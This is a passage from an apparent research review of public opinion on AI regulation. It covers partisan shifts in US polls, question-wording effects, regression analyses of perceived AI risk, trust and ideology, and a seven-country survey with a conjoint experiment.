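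The parties differ most over whom they trust to regulate AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 54% of Republicans trusted the US to regulate AI effectively in March 2025, compared with 36% of Democrats. By contrast, 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight policy areas in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

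Trust probably also inflates the party gap on questions that seem to be about regulation. Someone who says government has done "too little" is asking for more rules but also criticizing the people in office, who in 2026 were Republicans. This would explain why the two "too little" questions in the table produced larger gaps than Navigator's question about wanting more regulation. If this is right, the gap on "too little" questions should shrink under a Democratic president even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

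It is less clear whether the parties disagree about coordinating with other countries. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. But when the AI Policy Institute described shared safety standards for advanced AI, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported them, and the parties barely differed on the weapons treaty, which a UN agency would enforce. Asking people to choose between coordinating and acting independently may simply bring out their views on foreign policy.

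### How the parties changed places

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. According to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 37% were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The figure jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

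The overall figure has stayed flat, but opinion within each party has changed considerably. Republicans were more worried than Democrats from the start of the series. In 2023, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 46% of Democrats. In Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, the figures were 50% for Republicans and 51% for Democrats. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

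Polls from 2026 suggest that Democrats have since become the more worried party. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth. In October, 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans told Navigator Research that they were more anxious than hopeful. These questions differ from Pew's, so the results don't continue Pew's trend line, but both point in the same direction as the results of AP-NORC's question about pace.

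This helps explain the 2021 finding that conservatives were more averse to AI. Republicans were more worried at the time, and a researcher who repeated the study today might well find the opposite.

Although Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, they were slightly less supportive of regulating it. In a May 2023 YouGov poll, one of several older polls collected by the Program for Public Consultation, 79% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans said government should regulate AI heavily or somewhat. In August 2024, 65% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned that government would regulate AI too little than too much. Something other than worry must have held Republicans back, and the obvious candidate is their general dislike of regulating business. Political identity may therefore help predict support for regulation even after accounting for perceived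 risk, which regression studies can test.

The partisan gap in confidence in government has reversed even more clearly. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and compared their answers with those from 2024.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 54% | 70% |
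| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 65% | 53% |

The overall figures barely moved, so the national totals alone don't show the change by party. Fox News also found in January 2026 that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same share as in 2023.

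Republicans have also come to view AI companies more favorably. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports results from the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

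### Do people follow the president?

The natural explanation for the shift is that Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and promoted AI. The Washington Times (2026) links the shift to an administration that favours deregulation and competition with other countries. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may be reassuring some Republicans.

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, angered the administration in early 2026 by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The party gap in its Axios Harris poll ratings was only 1 point, as we would expect if partisans judge AI companies partly by how they get on with the president, although a single company isn't much evidence.

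Young people's fear for entry-level jobs, which Axios also mentions, can't explain much of the party difference, even though young people lean left. In the Harris data, 42% of Gen Z expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials, the most confident generation. Even if Gen Z's share were 10 percentage points larger among Democrats than among Republicans, this 9-point difference would add less than 1 point to the party gap, which was 8 points on a similar question.

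The timing only partly fits the presidential explanation, however. Pew found that Democrats' concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, but 15 of those 20 points came by 2023, under Joe Biden. The arrival of ChatGPT explains that earlier rise much better. Trump's return could explain at most the last 5 points of the Democratic rise, and some or all of the Republican fall.

Confidence in government may have changed without voters or politicians influencing each other's views on AI, because the government itself changed in 2025. A Democrat who trusted Biden's officials to regulate AI and doesn't trust Trump's may have the same opinion of AI as before.

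The best evidence on policy comes from the Program for Public Consultation, which asked about several proposals in February 2024, under Biden, and again in the summer of 2025, shortly after the Trump White House published a plan that advised against regulating AI. Republican support rose from 76% to 84% for testing AI systems before use, from 74% to 82% for government audits, and from 67% to 77% for making companies disclose how they trained their systems. It should have fallen if Republicans took their policy views from the president. Democratic support for these three measures fell by between 4 and 7 points.

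All three measures give federal officials power over companies. On two measures that need no inspectors, labels for deepfakes and a ban on deepfakes in campaign adverts, Republican support was 83% both times. Republicans may therefore have become more willing to give the government these powers because their own party was running it, whatever the president said about using them. The AI Policy Institute's finding on federal testing, where Republicans were 9 points ahead, is also consistent with this explanation.

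The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 proposal allowed an independent body to run the tests, while the 2025 proposal was for a government-run test, and because Democratic support also fell on the deepfake measures. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans simply adopt the president's position. In addition, 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, although Trump had publicly opposed slowing it down.

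Which party holds the presidency probably explains much of the change in whom people trust and may explain some of the change in how they see AI companies. It explains little about which rules they want. In experiments, researchers can test a party's influence more directly by telling randomly chosen people where the party stands.

### Party compared with gender, age and AI use

Women worry more about AI than men do, and Democrats worry more than Republicans by about the same margin. In Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 68% of women and 58% of men said AI was advancing too quickly. Navigator found that 45% of women and 34% of men were more anxious than hopeful, an 11-point gap, compared with a 12-point gap between the parties.

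Women are more likely than men to be Democrats, so part of the party gap could be a gender gap. In the AI Policy Institute's figures, women made up 64% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans, a difference of 17 points. If women are 10 points more likely than men to say AI is moving too fast, that difference would account for only roughly 2 points of a party gap. AP-NORC found a 22-point party gap on the question of pace, so gender would explain very little of it.

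Age differences are less consistent. In the Fox News poll, 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those aged 65 or over put protecting the public before innovation, a gap of 22 points compared with 6 between the parties. But in the USC survey the generations differed by only 5 points on whether government does too little, and in the Vanderbilt poll the youngest and oldest groups were 2 points apart. Young people are sometimes more cautious than older people. Balara (2025) reports that voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to support slower, more careful development, and in the AP-NORC poll people under 30 were more worried about AI's pace than people over 60.

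Young people's concern about AI has risen quickly, which may account for some of this. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 43% of those 65 and over. By June 2026, the figures were 55% and 59%. Perhaps young adults now share older adults' worry but not yet their view that government should address it urgently.

Anxiety about AI differs far more by how often people use it than by party, but support for more regulation varies much less with use. Navigator found that 58% of people who rarely or never use AI were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 26% of frequent users. Yet 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all respondents. Even among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more. In the USC survey, 73% of daily users and 76% of non-users said government was doing too little. The highest figure, 84%, was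 among people who use AI less than once a month.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that support for regulation follows from a general like or dislike of AI. People who use a technology don't necessarily trust it. In a March 2026 poll, 51% said they used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The idea may still hold for bans, where the affect heuristic should predict support best, but none of these polls breaks down support for a ban by how often people use AI.

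Views on AI regulation differ more by what people expect from AI than by party. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative said government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. This 40-point gap is larger than the 24-point gap between parties. The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of expectations, because it uses two extreme groups and the very positive one is only 7% of the sample. Still, the result is consistent with perceived AI risk being the stronger predictor.

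None of these comparisons controls for other variables. Eichen and colleagues controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age, and the 12-point party gap on strict regulation was no longer statistically significant. Their conclusion that party has no significant effect may go too far. Ideology and party overlap heavily in the US, so holding ideology fixed removes much of what distinguishes Democrats from Republicans. It's quite possible that political identity matters and that ideology measures it better than party does.

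### How much depends on the question

Three polls in 2026 asked whether there was too little regulation of AI, and the share who agreed ranged from 45% to 76%. The lowest figure comes from a June poll of registered voters by The Center Square, a news service. In that poll, 13% said there was too much regulation, 23% said the amount was about right, and 19% chose none of the three answers. In the Annenberg survey, almost everyone chose one. Counting only voters who gave an opinion raises The Center Square's 45% to 56%, so undecided voters may explain about half of the gap with Annenberg's 65%. USC's 76% came months later, from a survey that also asked about data centres and distrust of technology companies, and either the timing or those other questions could have raised it.

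A poll can also make one party appear to lead by not offering "neither" as an answer. When Fox News asked in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. AP-NORC let people reject both parties, and 39% did, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own party was better equipped.

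Some poll questions include an argument for the policy they ask about. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should address it, and 84% did. Someone who doubts the risk but sees no harm in Congress looking into it has no good way to answer. When the same voters read arguments for and against government testing, 59% supported it and 18% weren't sure. The two proposals differ, but the 25-point gap is a reason not to quote the 84% figure by itself.

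The sponsor's politics seem to matter less than the wording. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reports that 64% of voters said government needs to regulate AI when the alternative was letting the free market decide. That is close to Navigator's 66%, although Rasmussen's results tend to favour Republicans and Navigator advises progressives on their messages. Advocacy groups such as Demand Progress and the AI Policy Institute want AI regulated and choose questions that suit their campaigns. Their percentages are therefore less reliable than the differences between groups of respondents who answered the same question, although a loaded question can also shrink a party gap by getting nearly everyone to agree.

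Majorities still favour caution or regulation when pollsters mention possible harm to the industry. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advances that would keep the US ahead of countries like China. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes respondents as receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities still favoured the proposals.

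But these drawbacks fall on companies or the country. None of the questions above includes a personal drawback, such as paying more for software, waiting longer for a new medicine or losing a tool used at work. It is easy to support a rule when the drawbacks fall on someone else, and many Republicans and Democrats who now give the same answer might disagree if the rule affected them directly.

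## Regression studies in the United States: perceived risk, trust and ideology compared

People from different parties may also differ in how much they fear AI and whom they trust. Regression can separate these differences if the same people answered questions about all of them, but a poll broken down only by party can't. The most useful American example is Bullock and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 AIMS supplement, which used the same predictors for support for slowing AI down and support for banning advanced AI. Perceived AI risk predicted both much better than ideology or any kind of trust did.

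### What the researchers measured

Pauketat and colleagues recruited the 1,099 respondents from commercial online panels between May and July 2023, and matched them to the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. They asked about AI's risks, safety and development first, and left most questions about how people should treat AI until later, so that thinking about AI's welfare wouldn't influence answers about its dangers. Respondents read that "robots/AIs" meant intelligent entities built by humans, now or in the future, including virtual copies of human brains. Someone rating the danger of robots/AIs may therefore have imagined something more alarming than a chatbot.

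Bullock and colleagues averaged the answers into scales from 1 to 7. Their slowdown scale combines support for public campaigns to slow AI development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation (scored in reverse). The ban scale covers bans on smarter-than-human AI, on data centres large enough to train it, and on developing sentient AI. When respondents didn't have to choose between the two, they supported bans almost as much as slowing AI down, with averages of 4.7 and 4.8.

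Perceived risk is respondents' average agreement with the four statements about extinction and harm. They agreed most that AI may harm future generations (5.1) and least that it is likely to cause human extinction (3.9).

The other scales measured trust in government, companies and AI systems. On the government scale, the direct question about trust averaged 3.1, but the two questions about governments' power to regulate AI each averaged about 4.8. The company scale combined a direct question about trust with questions about whether the creators of language models put safety over profits and whether an AI's creators can control all its versions. The AI scale averaged people's trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.

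### Three steps

The researchers built their model in three steps, starting with age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, political orientation and how often people encounter AI or stories about it. They then added the three trust scales, and finally perceived risk. At each step they estimated the two outcomes together using seemingly unrelated regressions. This method accounts for the fact that someone who supports a slowdown more than the model predicts will often support bans more than predicted too.

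The table gives standardised coefficients. Those in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Predictor | Slowdown, step 1 | Slowdown, step 2 | Slowdown, step 3 | Bans, step 1 | Bans, step 2 | Bans, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | (0.02) | (0.01) | (−0.03) | 0.11 | 0.10 | (0.04) |
| Trust in government | – | 0.23 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | – | −0.27 | −0.14 | – | −0.11 | (0.05) |
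| Trust in AI systems | – | −0.37 | −0.18 | – | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived AI risk | – | – | 0.49 | – | – | 0.59 |
| Variance explained | 8% | 28% | 46% | 6% | 20% | 46% |

The standard deviation is 1.62 points for perceived risk and 1.63 for support for bans, so the coefficient for bans means that each extra point of perceived risk goes with about 0.6 points more support. If two people are alike on every other predictor, but one scores 3 on perceived risk and the other 6, the model predicts that the second will score 1.8 points higher on support for bans and 1.4 points higher on support for slowing AI down.

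People who score three points higher on trust in government score only about 0.4 points higher on support for bans, and people who score three points higher on trust in AI systems score about 0.5 points lower. The researchers don't report a standard deviation for ideology. If it is about 1.2 steps on the five-step scale, as in a similar national sample, a very conservative person would score only 0.2 points higher on support for bans than a very liberal one.

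Demographic differences were small too. In the full model, women supported bans slightly more than men (0.11) and older people slightly more than younger people (0.08), while education made no difference. The published coefficient of 0.16 for exposure to AI in the full model for slowdowns is probably a copying error. The figure and its test statistic are identical to those for trust in government, and exposure has a coefficient of −0.03 in a nearly identical model.

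An individual's support is still hard to predict. The full model's prediction of a person's support for bans is typically off by 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 points when guessing the average for everyone.

### How much of the credit belongs to perceived risk

Adding the trust scales raised the variance explained by 20 percentage points for slowdowns and 14 for bans. Adding perceived risk afterward raised it by a further 18 and 26. These increases don't measure each variable's separate contribution, because any variance that two predictors both explain is counted toward the one added first.

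In the paper, perceived risk correlates at 0.60 with support for slowdowns and at 0.64 with support for bans, so if it had been entered into the regressions first, it would have explained 36% and 41% of the variance. The other predictors would then have added only 10 and 5 percentage points. Comparing the two orders of entry separates the variance that only perceived risk explains from the variance it shares with the other predictors.

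| Source of the variance explained | Slowdown | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk only | 18% | 26% |
| Trust, ideology, demographics and exposure only | 10% | 5% |
| Shared | 18% | 15% |
| Total | 46% | 46% |

The data don't show which predictor the shared part should be attributed to. It belongs to trust if distrust of AI makes people see danger, and to perceived risk if seeing danger makes people distrust AI. For bans, the ranking is the same either way, because all the other predictors together explain 20% even with the whole shared part, less than the 26% that only perceived risk explains. For slowdowns, the ranking could change, because the other predictors would explain 28% with the shared part and perceived risk only 18% without it. The evidence that perceived risk is the best predictor is therefore stronger for strict regulation than for soft regulation.

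### Why conservatism stops mattering

Conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans than liberals, and adding the trust scales hardly changed this difference. Adding perceived risk reduced the ideology coefficient from 0.10 to 0.04.

The size of the drop shows how strongly conservatism and perceived risk were associated. Adding a predictor to a regression changes each existing coefficient by the new predictor's coefficient multiplied by the association between the two predictors. Here the change was 0.06 and perceived risk's coefficient was 0.59, which implies an association of about 0.1. People who were one standard deviation more conservative therefore saw about 0.1 standard deviations more risk than others with the same demographics and trust. The slowdown model implies nearly the same figure.

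Conservatives in 2023 may have favoured bans a little more because they saw a little more danger. If so, the near-zero coefficient in the full model is only ideology's direct effect, and its total effect is closer to 0.11, which is still small. Religion could also be involved. Pauketat and colleagues found that being religious was one of the most consistent predictors of attitudes in the survey, but Bullock and colleagues didn't control for it.

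Conservatism didn't predict support for a slowdown at any step, even though conservatives saw more risk. The wording may explain this, because two of the three slowdown statements mention government regulation and none of the ban statements mentions government. A conservative who fears AI but dislikes regulation could agree with the ban statements and hesitate over the slowdown ones, even though a government would have to enforce a ban.

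The same calculation applies to trust in AI companies, which no longer predicts support for bans once perceived risk is in the model. People whose trust in the companies was one standard deviation higher perceived about 0.27 standard deviations less risk. Bullock and colleagues conclude that trust in companies may matter mainly through its effect on perceived risk. This fits the theory that people who can't judge a technology rely on their trust in whoever runs it, but it holds only if trust affects perceived risk and not the reverse.

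### Why trust in government changes sign

Bullock and colleagues write that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but this is true only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI systems. Before any adjustment, the scale measuring trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowdowns (−0.05) or bans (−0.01). Answers to the direct question about trust correlated negatively with both (−0.28 and −0.20, respectively).

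This happens because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI systems, and both kinds of trust go with less support for regulation. Trust in government correlates at 0.50 with trust in companies and at 0.39 with trust in AI systems. For slowdowns in step 2, trust in government contributes 0.23. Its correlation with trust in companies subtracts 0.27 × 0.50, and its correlation with trust in AI systems subtracts 0.37 × 0.39, or about 0.14 each. That leaves −0.05, the same as the raw correlation. Statisticians call this pattern suppression, because one variable hides another's relation to the outcome.

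A campaign looking for supporters of a ban should use the raw correlation, and it would gain nothing by contacting people who trust the government. The positive coefficient is more useful to a government that wants to know whether earning trust would raise support for its rules. Support would rise only if the coefficient reflects a causal effect and the government could earn trust without also increasing trust in AI companies.

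The government scale also measures more than trust. When the researchers replaced it with the direct question, the coefficients in the full model fell from 0.16 and 0.12 to 0.08 for both outcomes. Much of the apparent effect of trust may therefore come from believing that governments can regulate AI, since people who think regulation is impossible have little reason to support it. Bullock and colleagues describe the scale as closer to a measure of competence and warn against overinterpreting it.

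### Could the questionnaire have produced the result?

The questions about risk and the questions about bans may be too similar. A person who agrees that AI is likely to cause human extinction is already close to supporting a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Support for bans correlated at 0.64 with both perceived risk and another policy preference, support for a slowdown, so all three may partly measure the same thing, such as a general dislike of AI.

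The affect heuristic predicts such a pattern. It also predicts that perceived risk should predict support much less strongly once researchers control for people's overall feeling about AI. The closest measure of that feeling in the models is trust in AI systems, and perceived risk had a coefficient of 0.59 for bans even with that trust held fixed. The same data would allow a better test, because Pauketat and colleagues also asked how much admiration, excitement and other positive emotions people felt towards AI. Bullock and colleagues didn't include those answers in the models.

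A second worry is shared-method bias, which can distort results when one questionnaire measures both a predictor and an outcome. Some respondents agree with almost anything, and others try to be consistent, so they feel they should support restrictions after saying that AI is dangerous.

Bullock and colleagues used Harman's one-factor test to check whether the questionnaire itself was driving the answers. They put all the main variables into a single factor analysis, and one factor accounted for 37% of the variance, below the 50% threshold that would have suggested a problem. Even so, they write that the only real remedy is an independent source of data.

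The test is weak because it would miss a modest bias that still matters. If a tendency to agree with survey statements accounted for a tenth of the variance in both perceived risk and support for bans, it would add about 0.1 to their correlation, and the true correlation would be about 0.54 rather than 0.64.

Other results from the survey are more reassuring. Respondents expressed both trust in AI systems and fear of AI by agreeing with statements, so trust and fear would rise together if a habit of agreeing were the main influence on their answers. They correlated at −0.43, so people must have been responding mostly to what the statements meant. Average agreement was 4.9 for supporting government regulation that slows AI and 3.4 for opposing it. Given the first figure, perfectly consistent respondents would have averaged 3.1 on opposing it, so the overall lean towards agreement was slight,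 although some individuals may have leaned much further.

Even a slight tendency to agree with statements favours perceived risk over trust. It strengthens the relation between perceived risk and support for a ban, because people express both by agreeing, and weakens the expected negative relation between trust in AI and support for a ban. It may also help explain why perceived risk predicted support for bans (0.59) better than support for slowdowns (0.49), because the slowdown scale includes a reversed statement that partly cancels out this tendency and the ban scale doesn't. The difference is about three times its standard error, judging by the published figures, so it probably isn't chance.

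Some predictors were also measured more reliably than others. Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently people answer the questions in a scale, has a maximum of 1. It was 0.88 for perceived risk but only 0.64 for trust in government, and political orientation was measured with a single question. Noise in a measure usually shrinks its coefficient, so better questions might make trust in government and ideology look somewhat more important. But noise can't explain why perceived risk was a stronger predictor than trust in AI systems, because the scale for trust in AI systems had an alpha of 0.90.

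### What a single survey from 2023 can't settle

Bullock and colleagues accept that the data can't show whether perceived risk came before support for bans, because each respondent answered the AIMS questions only once. They call for experiments and repeated surveys. They didn't preregister their hypotheses, which they tested on existing data. They also acknowledge that the questionnaire's heavy focus on AI's risks and safety may have influenced people's answers.

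Perceived risk still varies enough to be a useful predictor, although opinion has moved since 2023. In October 2025, 48.6% of the 2,519 US adults in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) saw AI as very or extremely risky for society. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey of seven countries including the US, found a larger coefficient for high perceived risk than for ideology or trust in government.

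The result for conservatism is more likely to be out of date. It seems to have depended on conservatives seeing more danger in AI, but Anderson and Bishop reported that by 2025 Republicans were no more concerned than Democrats. If ideology still influences support for bans through perceived risk, its coefficient may now be close to zero even in a model that omits perceived risk, or may have changed sign.

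Trust in government could have changed in a similar way. Pauketat and colleagues asked about it when Joe Biden was president, and people who trusted the federal government were probably more likely to be liberal. Under Donald Trump, they are more likely to be conservative. The positive coefficient may survive that change, because the researchers controlled for political orientation, but only a new survey could confirm it.

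### Fear of AI or fear of technology?

A general wariness of technology might explain both fear of AI and support for a ban, but the AIMS models include no measure of it.

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,524 US adults in May 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT. It measured techno-scepticism by agreement with four statements, including that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" and that new technologies are more about profit than about improving lives. It also measured general risk aversion (towards risks in everyday life), individualism and egalitarianism, the last two being values from cultural cognition theory.

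Respondents then said whether they and society would benefit from AI, and whether AI should be used, carefully managed and regulated by the government. The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that also estimates each attitude from several questions.

The full model explained 20% of the variance in support for government regulation. This fell to 8% when the researchers removed the direct influence of the four values, but only to 19% when they removed the influence of perceived benefit. General values therefore predicted support for regulation much better than people's expectations of what AI would do for them.

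This is awkward for the affect heuristic, although the theory makes its strongest predictions about bans, and this question was about regulation in general.

Techno-scepticism can't account for all of the 12 points that the four values added. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues link support for governing AI mainly to broader views about regulation, such as individualism and political orientation. Unexpectedly, people who were generally risk-averse were, if anything, more supportive of using AI, while techno-sceptics were less supportive. General risk aversion and techno-scepticism are evidently different traits, and only techno-scepticism resembles what psychologists call general technology risk perception.

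Neither study directly compares fear of AI with fear of technology in general. Bullock and colleagues did not measure general wariness of technology, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not measure perceived AI risk. O'Shaughnessy's respondents did rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, genetically modified food, coal power, vaccines and synthetic biology. Averaging those ratings would give a good measure of general technology risk perception that excludes AI, but the researchers used them as outcomes to compare with AI rather than as predictors.

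The possible effect of general wariness can still be estimated. The whole 2021 model explained 20% of the variance in support for regulation, so no single variable in it can have correlated with support much above 0.45. Suppose that general wariness correlates at 0.45 with support for bans and at 0.6 with perceived AI risk. Given the AIMS correlation of 0.64 between perceived risk and support for bans, the coefficients would be about 0.58 for perceived AI risk and 0.10 for general wariness. Wariness would have to correlate at 0.8 with both perceived AI risk and support for bans to remove the effect of perceived AI risk entirely.

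The calculation is only a guide, because its assumptions come from a different year and a different outcome. It suggests that general wariness of technology is unlikely to replace perceived AI risk as the best predictor, though wariness might still be an important cause. If it makes people see danger in AI, its total effect in this example would be 0.45, about three-quarters of it through perceived risk.

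Some evidence links general attitudes to concern about AI. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) analysed a May 2024 survey of 1,330 US adults. Concern about AI was related to trust in science, experience with tools like ChatGPT, and whether people favoured unrestricted innovation or the precautionary principle, the idea that nobody should go ahead with something new until they are reasonably sure it is safe. The outcomes were concern about AI and support for developing it, so the study doesn't show whether those general attitudes predict support for a ban.

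Fear of technology in general may also be getting harder to separate from fear of AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about technology before they mentioned AI, so that opinions about AI wouldn't affect the answers. That was a sensible precaution in 2021, but people who say today that they worry about where technology is leading may well be thinking of AI already.

### Ideology and trust depend on the kind of rule

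Conservatives in the 2021 survey were less keen than liberals on using AI and expected less benefit from it, but they were also less supportive of government regulation. Two years later, conservatives in the AIMS survey were slightly more supportive of bans. Timing may explain part of the difference, but the surveys also measured different outcomes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked explicitly about regulation by the government, which should matter to conservatives.

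*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found clear party differences among politicians too. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, Republican officials were less supportive than Democrats of regulating AI in general and of specific rules such as checking hiring software for bias. These differences are not comparable with the near-zero coefficients in the full AIMS model, because elected officials usually have firmer party loyalties than the public and the researchers controlled for demographics but not for perceived risk or trust.

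In the public sample of *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), people further to the political right were less supportive of governments passing regulations now for AI with subjective experience. Religious people were more supportive of banning such systems. Both results fit the idea that the right objects more to government regulation than to prohibition as such, and the second is another reason to control for religion.

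Trust in companies is more consistently associated with support for lenient rules. David and colleagues (2024), cited by Palm and colleagues, found that Americans who trusted technology corporations more preferred that the companies regulate themselves. In the AIMS data, trust in companies also predicted less support for a slowdown, even after the researchers controlled for perceived risk.

Trust in AI itself can go with greater support for oversight. *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* examined views of AI tools that help doctors make clinical decisions. People who were more comfortable with the use of one such tool were more likely to want the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, to approve it. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suggest that people may treat approval as a sign that a tool is safe and effective.

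In the AIMS survey, people who trusted AI systems were less supportive of slowdowns and bans. The two findings are compatible because a slowdown or a ban keeps a technology away from people who like it, whereas approval lets them use it with more confidence. If a survey combined approval, slowdowns and bans into one scale of support for regulation, trust in AI could easily appear to make no difference.

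## Surveys in several countries

Most of the evidence so far on risk, trust and ideology comes from American respondents. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, is the broadest check on whether it holds elsewhere. They surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. People who saw AI as a risk were again more supportive of regulation, but perceived risk was a much weaker predictor than in the American-only data. Ideology and trust in government made little difference.

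### Who agrees that AI needs regulation

Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.3. The table shows how much support differed between two groups that were alike on the other predictors, including country. Differences in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Comparison | Difference in support, in points |
|---|---|
| See AI as a risk, rather than as an opportunity | 0.63 |
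| See AI as neither, rather than as an opportunity | −0.21 |
| High rather than low knowledge of AI | 0.26 |
| High rather than low trust in technology companies | (0.13) |
| High rather than low trust in government | (0.12) |
| Left rather than centre | (0.09) |
| Right rather than centre | (−0.04) |
| Aged 65 or over, rather than 18 to 34 | 0.60 |
| High rather than low education | 0.66 |
| High rather than low income | 0.62 |

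People counted as having high knowledge if they answered three factual questions correctly, such as which of four companies develops AI. Only 23% did.

Age, education and income predicted support about as well as perceived risk did, whereas in the 2023 American survey education made no difference to support for bans. This may be because agreeing that AI "requires regulation" commits people to very little, so the answers may partly show who has thought about the subject. The education result also depends on few people in some countries. Only 3% of the British sample, about 60 people, had low education, and the survey company gave some respondents 16 times the average weight to make up for such shortages.

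The bigger puzzle is perceived risk. Its correlation with support was only 0.11, compared with 0.60 or more in the American survey. Several differences between the surveys could explain this:

- Lundgren and Tallberg asked one question about whether AI is an opportunity or a risk. Someone who thinks AI is both very useful and very dangerous has to answer somewhere in the middle. The American scale covered harm alone.
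- About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, and the main analysis includes them. Careless answers weaken any correlation.
- Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also the most supportive of regulation, which lowers a correlation calculated across all seven countries.
- People who called AI neither a risk nor an opportunity were the least supportive. Some of them probably choose the middle answer to everything, and a correlation can't capture a dip in the middle of a scale.

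The last two affect the correlation more than the regression, which compares people within countries and treats the middle group separately. Even in the regression, the gap of 0.63 points is modest. The outcome probably matters too, since people who see little danger can still agree that AI needs some rules. Separate regressions for each country would show whether perceived risk matters less outside the US, but the published regression pools all seven countries.

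### What people choose when aims compete

People who agree that AI needs regulation may want it for different reasons. Lundgren and Tallberg studied what people want from regulation using a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between policy packages whose features vary at random.

Each respondent considered AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, in random order. For each area, they read a short text about hopes and worries, such as higher productivity and lost jobs, and said whether they expected AI to affect them personally. They then saw three pairs of proposals. Every proposal had an aim (strengthening either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation), a rule-maker (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

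A computer picked the features at random, ruling out only pairs of identical proposals, so safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to come from government or to apply internationally. Any difference in how often people chose the two kinds of proposal must therefore be due to the aim.

People chose about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12 points. They also preferred government to firms, and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each.

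The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so people could not choose between safety and innovation, and including those pairs moves both figures towards 50%. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 61% of the time.

Still, many respondents can't have felt strongly. They chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen affected their choices about as much as its aim did. This order effect doesn't bias the result, because each aim appeared equally often in both positions. Respondents rated safety proposals only 0.2 points higher than innovation proposals, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of the scale.

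The experiment doesn't directly measure support for strict regulation, because neither aim requires a ban. A rule to strengthen safety could be a ban or a testing requirement.

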